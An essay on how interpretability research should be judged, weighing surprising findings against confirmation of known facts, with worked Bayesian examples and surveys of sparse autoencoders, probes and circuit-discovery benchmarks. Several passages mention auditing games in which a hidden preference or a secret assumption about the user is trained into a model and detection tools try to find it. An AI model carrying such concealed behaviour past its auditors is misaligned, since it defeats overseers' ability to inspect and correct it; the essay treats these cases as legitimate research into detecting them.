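# Should interpretability research be judged by whether it surprised anyone?

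## What interpretability research finds, and who can be surprised by it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, either by studying its internal workings or by producing explanations of its outputs. The field exists because nobody writes a modern model's abilities by hand. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that developers design only the training process and, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Some findings confirm what people already believed about a model, and others provide new knowledge. Researchers disagree about how much credit each kind deserves, partly because a result can surprise only someone who expected something else.

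Much of the recent work is on language models. A language model takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this through many layers, each of which uses weights fixed by training to produce long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone with full access to the model can read these numbers, but it is hard to work out what they represent.

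### What a finding looks like

The simplest finding is a feature, a property of the input that a person can understand and that the model's activations encode. For the token "dog", for example, the activations may encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*).

A circuit is a path through the model that produces some behaviour by connecting features or the components that compute them. Rai and colleagues give the example of the induction circuit, which continues repeated text and which Elhage and colleagues found in a toy model in 2021. Suppose the name Dursley has appeared once, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text has now reached "Mr D" again. The circuit uses two attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to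 another. The previous-token head has already written into the activations at "urs" that the token before it was "D". At the new "D", the induction head reads this information and raises the probability that "urs" comes next.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect a concept from a model's activations alone, and the researcher chooses that concept beforehand. *Position*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), describes a collection of 113 such tests that Kantamneni and colleagues ran on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. One test was to detect whether a name belonged to a basketball player. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses it, because probes detect correlations and not causes, as Sharkey and colleagues caution.

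Other methods explain why a model produced a particular output, usually by scoring how much each part of the input contributed. If a model labels a photograph "fish", for example, such a method might give the highest scores to the pixels showing the angler's fingers. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on image models that did identify fish partly by the fingers holding them.

These methods need different levels of access. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. For example, a researcher alters the photograph, runs the model again and sees whether the label changes. White-box tools, such as probes and circuit studies, also read the activations or weights. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most interpretability methods are white-box, which in practice limits outsiders to models with public weights, although the safety worries behind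 much of the work concern powerful models that companies often keep closed. A company's staff may therefore know things about a model that nobody else can discover.

One white-box tool needs a longer introduction because so much of the argument about discovery turns on it. Individual neurons are a poor place to look for features. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons and so stores them in overlapping combinations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull the combinations apart. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder turns a list of activations, x, into another list, z, which can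 be much longer but has only a few entries that differ from zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from z. In one common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The squared term measures the rebuilding error. The term with λ adds up the sizes of the entries in z, so that a larger λ pushes more of them to zero.

Nobody specifies in advance what the entries should mean. Afterwards, a person, or more often a language model, compares texts on which one entry is high with texts on which it is low and proposes a name for the difference. Anthropic researchers used an SAE to find a Golden Gate Bridge feature, then manipulated it to make a chatbot bring up the bridge whatever the topic.

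SAEs lose a good deal of the information in a model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by an SAE with 16 million entries, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features an SAE finds also depend on the text it was trained on. SAEs trained on chat transcripts have a good feature for refusing harmful requests, which those trained on general text tend to lack. A feature's absence from an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

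### Confirming and revealing findings

A confirming finding is a result that its audience already expected or that matches a known fact about the model. A revealing finding is a true result that its audience did not know and would not have predicted. A surprising result that turns out to be an artefact does not count, because it reveals nothing about the model.

Peng and colleagues make a closely related distinction between tasks where the concept is an input and tasks where it is an output. A researcher building a probe for basketball players starts with the concept, while one asking which concepts in a headline predict how many people will engage with it is trying to find one. They use this distinction to explain SAEs' mixed record. SAEs did worse than simple alternatives, such as logistic regression or prompting the model, in two large evaluations where researchers had named the concepts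 beforehand, but they did well on open questions like the one about headlines. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know that surprise in a headline is associated with more clicks.

The type of task doesn't always predict whether the findings will be surprising. An open search can return a list that people familiar with the subject could have written from memory. A check against known answers can also produce discoveries, including errors in those answers. Sharkey and colleagues mention an SAE feature that tracked whether sentences were grammatically acceptable more accurately than the data set's official labels did.

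*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) covers AI agents that do interpretability research on circuits and whose hypotheses evaluators compare with published findings. Those findings are sometimes doubtful themselves. One described an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as a previous-token head, meaning that it attends mainly to the token before the current one. An agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. The evaluators then ran the head on 150 samples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is probably far more often than chance would produce, so the published label had some basis, but an agent that simply repeated it would have scored a match on a doubtful description.

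### Whose surprise?

Surprise is the gap between what a named audience expected before a result and what the result showed. Evans, Petroff and King (2026), in *Advancing science by designing for surprise*, illustrate the audience's role with a thought experiment about science in general. Two graduate students write dissertations with the same experiments, data and findings. One addresses the subfield whose intuitions shaped the work, where the findings will feel familiar, and the other addresses an equally relevant group with different assumptions. Evans and his coauthors argue that the second dissertation is worth more because it changes more people's minds. The sociologist Murray Davis (1971) had already observed in *That's Interesting!* that people who hear their own assumptions confirmed accept the claim as true but deny that it has any value.

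Suppose a model grades school essays, and an investigator reports that it gives longer essays higher marks even when the extra sentences add nothing. This report can be four different kinds of news, depending on what everyone knew beforehand.

An experimenter may have deliberately trained the preference for length into the model without telling the investigator. The investigator then learns something about the grader, while the experimenter learns only whether the investigator's tools can find such a preference. Researchers stage contests like this, called auditing games, because someone knows the correct answer and can check the result against it.

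Or perhaps nobody planted anything and nobody had looked. The vendor compared the model's marks with teachers' marks, found good agreement, and never tested the effect of padding an essay, so the fact is unknown to the whole field. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is partly about model errors that go unnoticed because existing evaluations miss the relevant data or type of failure. Such facts can be minor. Tjuatja and Neubig, in work that Peng and colleagues summarise, used SAEs to compare two sizes of the language model OLMo 2, and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Probably nobody had a firm opinion about this beforehand.

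If the vendor had tested for length, published a report that it made no difference, and convinced the people who study automated grading, the finding would contradict what the field believed. In image recognition, for example, many researchers had supposed that models recognise objects mainly by shape. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that the models relied on texture more heavily than people do, so the texture of an elephant's hide could count for more than the animal's outline. An audience in this position has a belief to give up, usually one with some evidence behind it, whereas readers of the OLMo result had no prior belief about the question.

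In the remaining version, everyone has known for years that long essays do well with this grader, and the investigator discovers that the model responds to the number of paragraph breaks and hardly at all to the number of words. This explains a known behaviour and yields a new prediction, that a pupil can gain marks by adding paragraph breaks alone. Research on arithmetic provides real examples. Nobody was surprised that a language model could add 36 and 59, but Lindsey and colleagues found, as Peng and colleagues recount, that the model got 95 by combining one feature for a units digit of 5 with another for a sum of roughly 40 and 50. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small model that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, by using a Fourier transform, a method that researchers recognised only in retrospect.

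A single result can fit more than one of these descriptions. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model writing a rhyming couplet, and found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which then ended with "rabbit". Further experiments, in which they intervened on the activations, supported the interpretation that the model had planned its rhyme. People already knew that models could rhyme, but the mechanism was new. It also contradicted the view of anyone who had assumed that a system producing one token at a time must improvise its line endings.

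The audience can be divided further. A teacher who has spent twenty years watching pupils pad their essays will not be surprised that the grader rewards length, but the official who bought the system on the strength of the vendor's report may be alarmed. If both had written down beforehand how likely they thought the finding was, the difference between them could be measured. Without such a record, surprise is easy to misjudge, because hindsight bias leads people to rate a result as more predictable once they know it. Readers also need different things from the finding. Orgad and colleagues distinguish developers, who might change the training data, from end users, who must decide when to trust or override an output. The teacher may therefore still want to know which marks to override, even though the finding was no surprise.

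Researchers apply three standards to such findings. Some would reward surprise, as Evans and colleagues would throughout science, giving a well-supported result more credit the more it changes the beliefs of a relevant audience. Others want a method to recover known answers before anyone relies on it to find unknown ones. A third group, including Orgad and colleagues, asks whether a finding led to decisions outside interpretability that people would not otherwise have made.

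## The case for rewarding surprising findings

The argument for surprise starts from information theory, the mathematical study of communication. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so one that people thought 95% likely carries about 0.07 bits, and one they thought 5% likely carries about 4.3. Evans and colleagues write more bluntly that only surprises carry new information. In their example, readers learn very little from a study showing that people in a conservative town tend to vote Republican, however well the researchers carried it out.

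Evans and his coauthors believe that most papers resemble this study. They call such papers cautious confirmations, because each result is presented as the expected next step from earlier work. The incentives favour this, since reviewers come from the author's own field and scientists cite sources close to their own work roughly 500% more than distant ones. Evans and his coauthors conclude that a paper's value depends on what it shows, whose view it changes and by how much. Strange claims still need strong evidence. A field usually has a good deal of evidence for its prevailing view, so an author who wants to change that view substantially needs extraordinary evidence. Someone who convinced physicists that objects can travel faster than light would become famous, but pressing the claim without enough evidence would get them ignored or punished.

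Evans and colleagues object to HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known, because a researcher who stumbles on an odd pattern and writes it up as a prediction hides the most useful part, that the field expected something else. They want authors to set out what informed readers expected, then what the evidence shows, then how those readers should change their minds.

Two empirical findings support rewarding surprise, but neither is very strong evidence. A 2017 study looked at questions that most people get wrong, such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. When respondents also guessed what others would answer, the correct answer tended to be the one that more people gave than the crowd predicted. But this works because some respondents already know the answer, and nobody does when a finding is new. The second finding is that papers combining topics and fields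 in the most surprising ways are about five times more likely to become very highly cited. Citations are better evidence of what scientists notice than of what they learn.

### Peirce, Popper and the odds

French and Murphy (2021) observe in *The Value of Surprise in Science* that scientists often present results as surprising "as if that is a good thing". The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave a reason to think it is good in *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903). He said that an event that fulfils an expectation strengthens the habits of thinking behind that expectation but "teaches us nothing new". A surprise upsets those habits and makes people want an explanation. Peirce called the step from the surprise to a possible explanation abduction, and he set out its form in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*. If someone observes a surprising fact, C, and C would be only natural if A were true,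 then there is some reason to suspect A.

Suppose the essay grader gives different marks to two essays with the same words. If it rewarded paragraph breaks, and one essay had more of them, the difference would be expected, so an investigator has reason to suspect that it does. Peirce was clear that this conclusion is a conjecture. In 1958, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt questioned what is logical about inventing hypotheses this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Abduction*. The investigator must already have thought of paragraph breaks to reason that they would explain the difference, so surprise gives a reason to look for an explanation but doesn't supply one.

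Karl Popper argued that a confirmation should count for a theory only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people without the theory would have expected to fail. In his lecture *Science* (1957), he recalled Vienna in 1919, where admirers of Freud and of the psychologist Alfred Adler saw the two men's theories confirmed everywhere. Popper once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper realised that Freud's theory and Adler's could each explain a man who drowns a child as easily as a man who dies trying to save one. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear shifted slightly away from it. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, and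 a clear failure would have refuted the theory. Arthur Eddington's expedition found the shift.

Popper was asking which theories are scientific, not how probable they are. But the idea that he and Peirce share is easy to put into numbers with Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and some evidence E,

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E given H) / P(E given not H)

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the evidence is if H is true with how probable it is if H is false.

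Suppose the official who bought the essay grader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1:4, that it rewards length for its own sake. An investigator tells her that longer essays tend to get higher marks. This was 95% likely if the grader rewards length and 90% likely if it doesn't, because able pupils often write more. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so her probability rises from 20% to 21%. The investigator then pads some essays with empty sentences, and their marks go up. Suppose this was 80% likely if the grader rewards length and 5% likely if it doesn't. The ratio is now 16, so this result alone would have moved her odds from 1:4 to 4:1 and her probability from 20% to 80%.

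A teacher who was already 95% sure would move only to 99.7% after the same padding experiment. The likelihood ratio is 16 for both, but only the official has changed her mind. Evans and colleagues hold that a paper's value depends on its audience in this sense.

The calculation also shows that an unsurprising result can be informative. Suppose the padded essays had not gained any marks. The official thought this was 80% likely, so it would hardly have surprised her. Yet the ratio would have been 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, and her probability would have fallen from 20% to 5%, which is useful to know about a system that marks children's work. A reviewer who rewarded only surprising outcomes would undervalue this experiment if it came out as most people expected. Bayes' rule gives a better reason to reward experiments that could have surprised people than to reward only those that did.

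Improbable evidence isn't always informative. If someone tosses a coin 20 times, the exact sequence that results had about one chance in a million of occurring. It carries 20 bits of information by Shannon's measure, but normally nobody learns anything from it, because every hypothesis under consideration made it equally likely, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. Evidence has to be unexpected under the rival hypotheses, so it is important to name the right rivals. Popper admits in a footnote that about half of the shift in the stars' positions also follows from classical physics, on one theory of light. Finding a shift of the size general relativity predicted was therefore stronger evidence against that rival than finding some shift.

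### When nobody knows what to test

To use the formula, a researcher needs a hypothesis to put into it. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, argue that interpretability researchers often don't have one. In a mature field, an experiment can test general relativity against a specific rival. But a physicist in the 1800s who listed every explanation they could think of for the sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is closer to that physicist's position, since researchers still dispute whether "features" are the right units to look for. Researchers therefore first need to find out which hypotheses deserve consideration, and a single summary number is a poor guide to that. When Olah and Jermyn tried a new way of training SAEs in their own work, the summary statistics looked promising, and they discovered that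 the statistics were misleading only when they inspected the features.

Olah and Jermyn would instead trust what they call the signal of structure, a pattern in the observations that is too rich to be noise and could not have come from the instrument or anything else but the object being studied. Robert Hooke did not need a significance test when he drew the cells he saw under a microscope in the seventeenth century. Olah and Jermyn see the same kind of structure in the weights that connect curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model. They add that such a finding remains credible even if the researcher picked it from hundreds of dull ones, because hundreds of attempts would not have produced it by chance.

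This fits the odds formula better than it might seem. The exact drawing of cells and the exact sequence of coin tosses are both improbable. But chance nearly always produces a shapeless sequence and almost never produces rows of neat compartments. The drawing is therefore strong evidence against noise, even for someone who doesn't know what the compartments are.

But noise is often not the only other explanation for a pattern. Olah and Jermyn warn about saliency maps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to a model's output. Some look detailed mainly because they reproduce the outlines of the original photograph, so the detail may have nothing to do with the model. Even a real signal shows only that something is there, and Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that people could argue over what the curve detector weights mean. The signal of structure is a good reason to publish an unexplained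 pattern and fund someone to investigate it, but a much weaker reason to accept the first explanation offered.

### Are sparse autoencoders better at discovery?

Peng and colleagues make a narrower claim about one tool. They argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. The failures they cite include the poor results on detecting named concepts, as well as failures to steer a model towards a given concept and to make a model unlearn one. The successes they cite include the work on headlines, addition and rhyme, as well as finding which concepts predict a congressional speaker's party.

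They also explain why we should expect these results. An SAE loses information, which is a handicap for anyone who wants to detect a particular concept. But someone who doesn't know what to look for needs a list of candidates, and an SAE supplies one that is long enough to be interesting but short enough to search. Errors also matter less here, because a researcher who gets a hypothesis from a feature, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks, can test it by labeling the headlines directly, without using the SAE again.

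The account is neat, and its authors present it tentatively, acknowledging a growing number of good results on known concepts. However, they drew the distinction to reconcile results they had already seen, so those results cannot test it. One of the main successes, a method called HypotheSAEs, is also their own work. Later comparisons are a fairer test, and their results are mixed.

In the most favourable study, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) passed texts through a language model and recorded which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features became active. In one test they hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations, while a language model asked to look for correlations found them only when the texts were in certain orders. When the researchers compared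 the outputs of different chatbots, the SAE method found larger differences than language models working alone, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. They also found that maths questions in a particular format made the model Tulu 3 add the phrase "I hope it is correct".

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared an adapted SAE method with an improved procedure in which a language model describes the differences between pairs of answers and groups the ones that recur. The two methods did about equally well on accuracy and on how interesting their findings were, as rated by other language models. Each also found differences that the other missed. After one model was fine-tuned on risky financial advice, its answers shrank from an average of 496 tokens to 68, and only the method without an SAE reported the change.

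Neither method found the secret in another model, which was trained to assume that the user was a woman. Both turned up side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model never voiced the assumption in the answers they collected. They ran the SAE only on those answers, not on the activations of the model under study, so this failure is weak evidence about what an SAE could find inside a model.

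The least favourable evidence comes from predicting engagement with headlines, the task Peng and colleagues use as an illustration. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one language model proposes hypotheses and another tests them statistically. Its hypotheses predicted engagement correctly 70% of the time, compared with 62% for those from HypotheSAEs. GPT-4o was correct 68% of the time without a list of hypotheses. The headline data set had fewer than 1,000 examples, which may not suit an SAE, and Sengupta, Marini and colleagues were testing their own system, as Jiang and colleagues were. But the system also outperformed HypotheSAEs on 40,000 congressional speeches, by 79% to 74%.

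Those speeches also show how a discovery can go wrong. HypotheSAEs reported that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was a strong sign of a Republican speaker. But the phrase comes mainly from whichever party has the majority, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the association reversed. The check that Peng and colleagues recommend would not have caught the error, because the phrase did go with Republicans in that data. The researcher had to think of the rival explanation, that the majority party uses the phrase more, which fit the evidence equally well.

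SAEs may also miss many of a model's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested four types of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three types recovered between 7% and 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. If real models are similar, SAEs will tend to miss rare features, which are probably the ones researchers are least likely to know about already. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also reports Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features, so the features an SAE lists depend partly on chance.

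Peng and colleagues are right that looking for unknown concepts is a different task from acting on known ones, but the difference doesn't settle which tool to use. They thought the alternatives to SAEs were less equipped to list unknown concepts, although in some comparisons language models now do this about as well as SAEs, or better. The remaining advantages of SAEs seem to be their lower cost and their ability to pick up small details. Which tool is better matters less to someone who wants to reward surprise than to people who build SAEs, because a true and unexpected finding deserves the same credit whichever tool produced it.

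### Choosing who will be surprised

Almost any finding will surprise somebody. If authors may choose their audience, as Evans and colleagues recommend, they can take an ordinary result to people who know little about the subject and present it as surprising. Evans and colleagues anticipate this objection, which they describe as HARKing in reverse, and reply that a surprising claim needs more evidence than an ordinary one. They say the best evidence is what the philosopher William Whewell called consilience in the 1840s, when independent lines of enquiry into different phenomena lead to the same conclusion. Authors should emphasize a surprise only as much as the strength and breadth of the evidence allow.

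Independent experiments are a good answer to the worry that a surprising result may be false. If two of them each have a likelihood ratio of 4, together they have a ratio of 16. But the multiplication works only if the experiments don't share a weakness, and in interpretability they easily can. Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations from real language models while holding one component at, or near, its random starting values. These partly random SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones on four standard tests. For example, they got 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable their features were, and 0.73 against 0.72 for whether researchers could use the features to make precise edits to the model. Someone who saw an ordinary SAE pass all four tests might count four independent reasons to believe that it had found the model's real features, even though an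 SAE that had learned much less would have passed them too.

Consilience also doesn't determine which audience a finding should surprise. If five sound, independent methods all showed that a language model's activations encode whether a word is a noun, the finding would be true and might well surprise school officials, but no interpretability researcher would learn anything from it. Evans and colleagues say that the audience must be relevant, but they list how to identify it as an open question. They hope that language models trained on a field's papers will help estimate what its members expect. An author might then know how surprised each audience would be, but someone would still have to decide whose surprise should count.

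## The case for confirming known facts first

Researchers learn little from a surprising result if their method would have produced one regardless of what the model was doing. Many therefore want a method to recover known facts before they believe its new findings.

Other sciences treat their instruments this way. A laboratory puts a new thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, where it knows the correct readings, before measuring a liquid whose temperature it doesn't know. For interpretability, the argument has three premises:

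1. People should trust an instrument on unknown objects only if it has given correct readings on known ones, or if they can check its readings in some other way.
2. Nobody has another way to check whether an explanation of an ordinary trained model is correct.
3. A method that succeeds on known models will probably succeed on unknown ones too.

If all three are true, recovering known facts is the main reason anyone could have to trust an interpretability method.

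Researchers can check the outputs of most machine learning models, for example by comparing an image classifier's labels with the photographs, but they have no answer key for what happens inside the models. They usually test a proposed circuit by disabling everything outside it and seeing whether the behaviour survives. To do this, they replace the disabled activations with zeros, averages, values from another input or something similar. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, warns that the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of methods.

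SAEs have a similar problem. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, the three types of SAE that missed most of the known features still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Someone who didn't know the true features might have been satisfied with that score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares several popular scores with the true quality of an SAE, a comparison that is possible only on synthetic models.

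### A test on a computer chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried popular methods of brain research on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, and a simulation reproduces all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and studied it while each game started up.

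Brain researchers often study a region by seeing what an animal can no longer do when that region is damaged. Jonas and Kording took a similar approach with a chip that ran video games, removing one transistor at a time. In 1,565 cases nothing changed, and in 1,560 no game would start. Some of the other transistors stopped only one game, so a researcher who didn't know the chip might have reported finding a Donkey Kong transistor. That claim would have been surprising but badly misleading, because transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that don't belong to any particular game.

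Jonas and Kording also measured how each transistor's switching varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as one might measure a neuron's response to light. A few transistors responded strongly, but none of the five examples they show is directly related to the pixel's brightness. A statistical method for tracing influence found some real connections between parts of the chip and missed others.

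Many of these results looked like results from real brains. Without knowing the chip's design, no one could have seen how little they explained. Jonas and Kording see little reason to trust a method on the brain if it fails on something as simple as this chip. But their test was hard in one respect, because a game uses many operations at once. They acknowledge that removing transistors might have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single calculation.

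### Networks with known circuits

Circuits that people have worked out by hand are one source of known answers in interpretability. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used several to test an algorithm called ACDC. The algorithm works backwards from a model's output, replacing the signal along one connection at a time with the signal from a different prompt. If the predictions barely change, it deletes the connection. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small, an early language model, gives more probability to endings above 17. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. It also recovered all five types of component in their circuit.

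However, hand-made circuits are a doubtful standard to check results against. Conmy and colleagues point out that the people who described them probably included unnecessary connections and missed important ones.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem with a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Because researchers know how the compiled network works, they know exactly what a method should find in it. For example, one program computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x", so that a, x, b, x gives 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. In the compiled network, one layer marks each "x" with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks up to each position.

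Real networks are much messier than compiled ones, in which most weights are zero and features aren't stored in overlapping combinations. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new networks to carry out known algorithms. During training, they repeatedly replaced one component's activations with those from a different input. The output had to change as the algorithm's would if the component belonged to the intended circuit, and stay the same if it didn't. This produced 86 networks whose weights look much more like those of ordinary networks.

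On the 16 networks in the main tests, ACDC clearly outperformed Subnetwork Probing. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the methods, so the better ground truth helped reveal one.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a wider comparison, with four tasks and five models. Only one of the models has a known circuit. For the others, they measure how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit preserves:

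f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is how much more weight the model gives to the correct answer than to a particular wrong one. The formula compares the circuit (C) with the full model (N) and with a model with every component disabled (∅). If m is the same for the circuit as for the full model, f is 1.

One method, which measures the effect of each connection exactly instead of estimating it, did almost perfectly on GPT-2. Across circuits of different sizes, its scores were on average 0.02 away from a perfect 1, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. But on the network with a known circuit, it scored 0.28 out of a perfect 1, while random guesses scored 0.44. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples. The two networks also differ, so the GPT-2 circuit may still be right. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a circuit must be the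 one a model uses just because it preserves the model's behaviour.

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether methods could find a particular variable inside a model. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If researchers have found the activations that store the carry, overwriting them with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The most successful method learned where to look from examples of how the variable should behave. SAE features generally did no better than individual neurons. When the variable was the answer to a multiple-choice question in Gemma 2, the trained method succeeded 95% of the time on average, neurons 84% and SAE features 73%.

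Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that a newer, more flexible version of the trained method raised the success rate for finding a city's continent in Llama 3.1 from 75% to 83%. They also warn that methods this flexible may find variables that the model doesn't contain.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise circuits in other networks, using InterpBench networks and a few similar ones. On 16 cases it had not seen, its median score was 0.946, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. All these cases came from artificially trained networks, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to that setting. They know of no established way to get provably correct circuits for real transformers.

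### Why a confirming result can be news

Confirming a known fact about a model can help researchers judge a method, even if they learn little about the model. Suppose a researcher has a tool for finding out what an essay grader rewards, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the tool works. She trains a copy of the grader to reward length, and the tool identifies length. She has learned nothing about the copy, but she now has evidence that the tool works. If a working tool would succeed 90% of the time, and a useless one would name length by luck 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 9, and the probability that the tool works rises from 50% to 90%.

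This affects how much she should believe the next result. The tool now indicates that the original grader rewards paragraph breaks, which she had thought only 5% likely. Suppose a working tool would give this result 80% of the time if the grader did reward them and 2% of the time if it didn't, while a useless tool would give it 10% of the time either way. Without the test on the copy, this result would have raised her probability from 5% to 28%. With the test, it raises her probability from 5% to 58%.

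Confirmations become less valuable as they accumulate. If she had already been 99% sure that the tool worked, a successful test on the copy would have raised her confidence only to 99.9%. She would have learned much more from a failure.

### Does success carry over?

The calculation assumes that the tool works as well on the original grader as on the copy. This assumption is the weakest part of the case for confirmation. To test a tool against a known answer, researchers need to know which algorithm the network learned. They can't be sure of this if they train the network in the ordinary way, and if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, it may not resemble an ordinary network.

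It is hard to know what an ordinary network has learned. For example, Mueller and colleagues tested methods for finding a variable that represents the carried 1 when Gemma 2 does addition, and the methods did no better than chance. The researchers note that Gemma 2 may not have such a variable, in which case the methods were right not to find it.

Forcing a network to learn an algorithm can distort the network. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. They suggest this is why some gradient-based methods did badly. They also call their benchmark a worst-case test, arguing that if a method can't find the right circuit in such small, simple networks, it won't succeed on the most advanced language models. But if the small gradients are to blame, a method could fail on these networks and still work on ordinary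 ones.

A method can also do well on compiled networks for reasons that don't apply to ordinary ones. ACDC did poorly on two compiled networks when it replaced internal signals with those from a different prompt, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Many researchers distrust using zeros on ordinary networks because it can put a network into a state it would never normally reach. Someone who tuned ACDC on compiled networks might therefore choose the wrong setting for ordinary ones.

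Korznikov and colleagues provide more direct evidence. The best type of SAE they tested recovered 99.9% of the artificial features when all were equally common, but only 43% when some were rare, as in real models. A researcher who ran only the easier test would have been far too confident in the SAE.

More realistic tests reduce this problem. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations with correlated and hierarchical features. SAEs trained on them had several weaknesses that researchers had already seen in SAEs trained on language models, such as rebuilding activations well without learning good features. This resemblance is a reason to expect other results to carry over. But the known answers still include only what somebody thought to put in, and a tool that detects a cue researchers suspect may miss others.

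### Checking the claim as well as the method

Some explanations can be checked without relying on the tool's record on known cases. If a tool suggests that a grader rewards paragraph breaks, anyone can add some and see whether the marks go up. If they do, the tool's reliability hardly matters. Claims about a model's internal workings are harder to check directly, so success on known cases matters more for them.

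*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee et al.) proposes three standards for interpretability claims, none of which requires a claim to surprise anyone. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning a specific test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning researchers find the same mechanism across repeated runs and varied inputs. And it should be predictive, meaning it implies something about what the model will do in new conditions.

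One of their examples is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el". The neuron may respond to doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or it may respond to men. Both explanations fit any text that resembles the training data, so repeating the test on such text can't decide between them. Researchers need a case where the two explanations predict different results, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor.

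Lee and colleagues score four families of methods against these standards: SAEs, probes, attention and concept bottleneck models. Researchers use attention to explain an output by looking at which tokens the model attended to. Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts chosen by experts, then base their output on them.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
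| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. The scores are judgments about whole families, though, and a particular claim can do better or worse than the method behind it. For example, ACDC produced a surprising outline of the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to predict gendered pronouns. Besides relying on ACDC's record with known circuits, Conmy and colleagues checked that the outline matched what the model did in normal runs, with nothing disabled.

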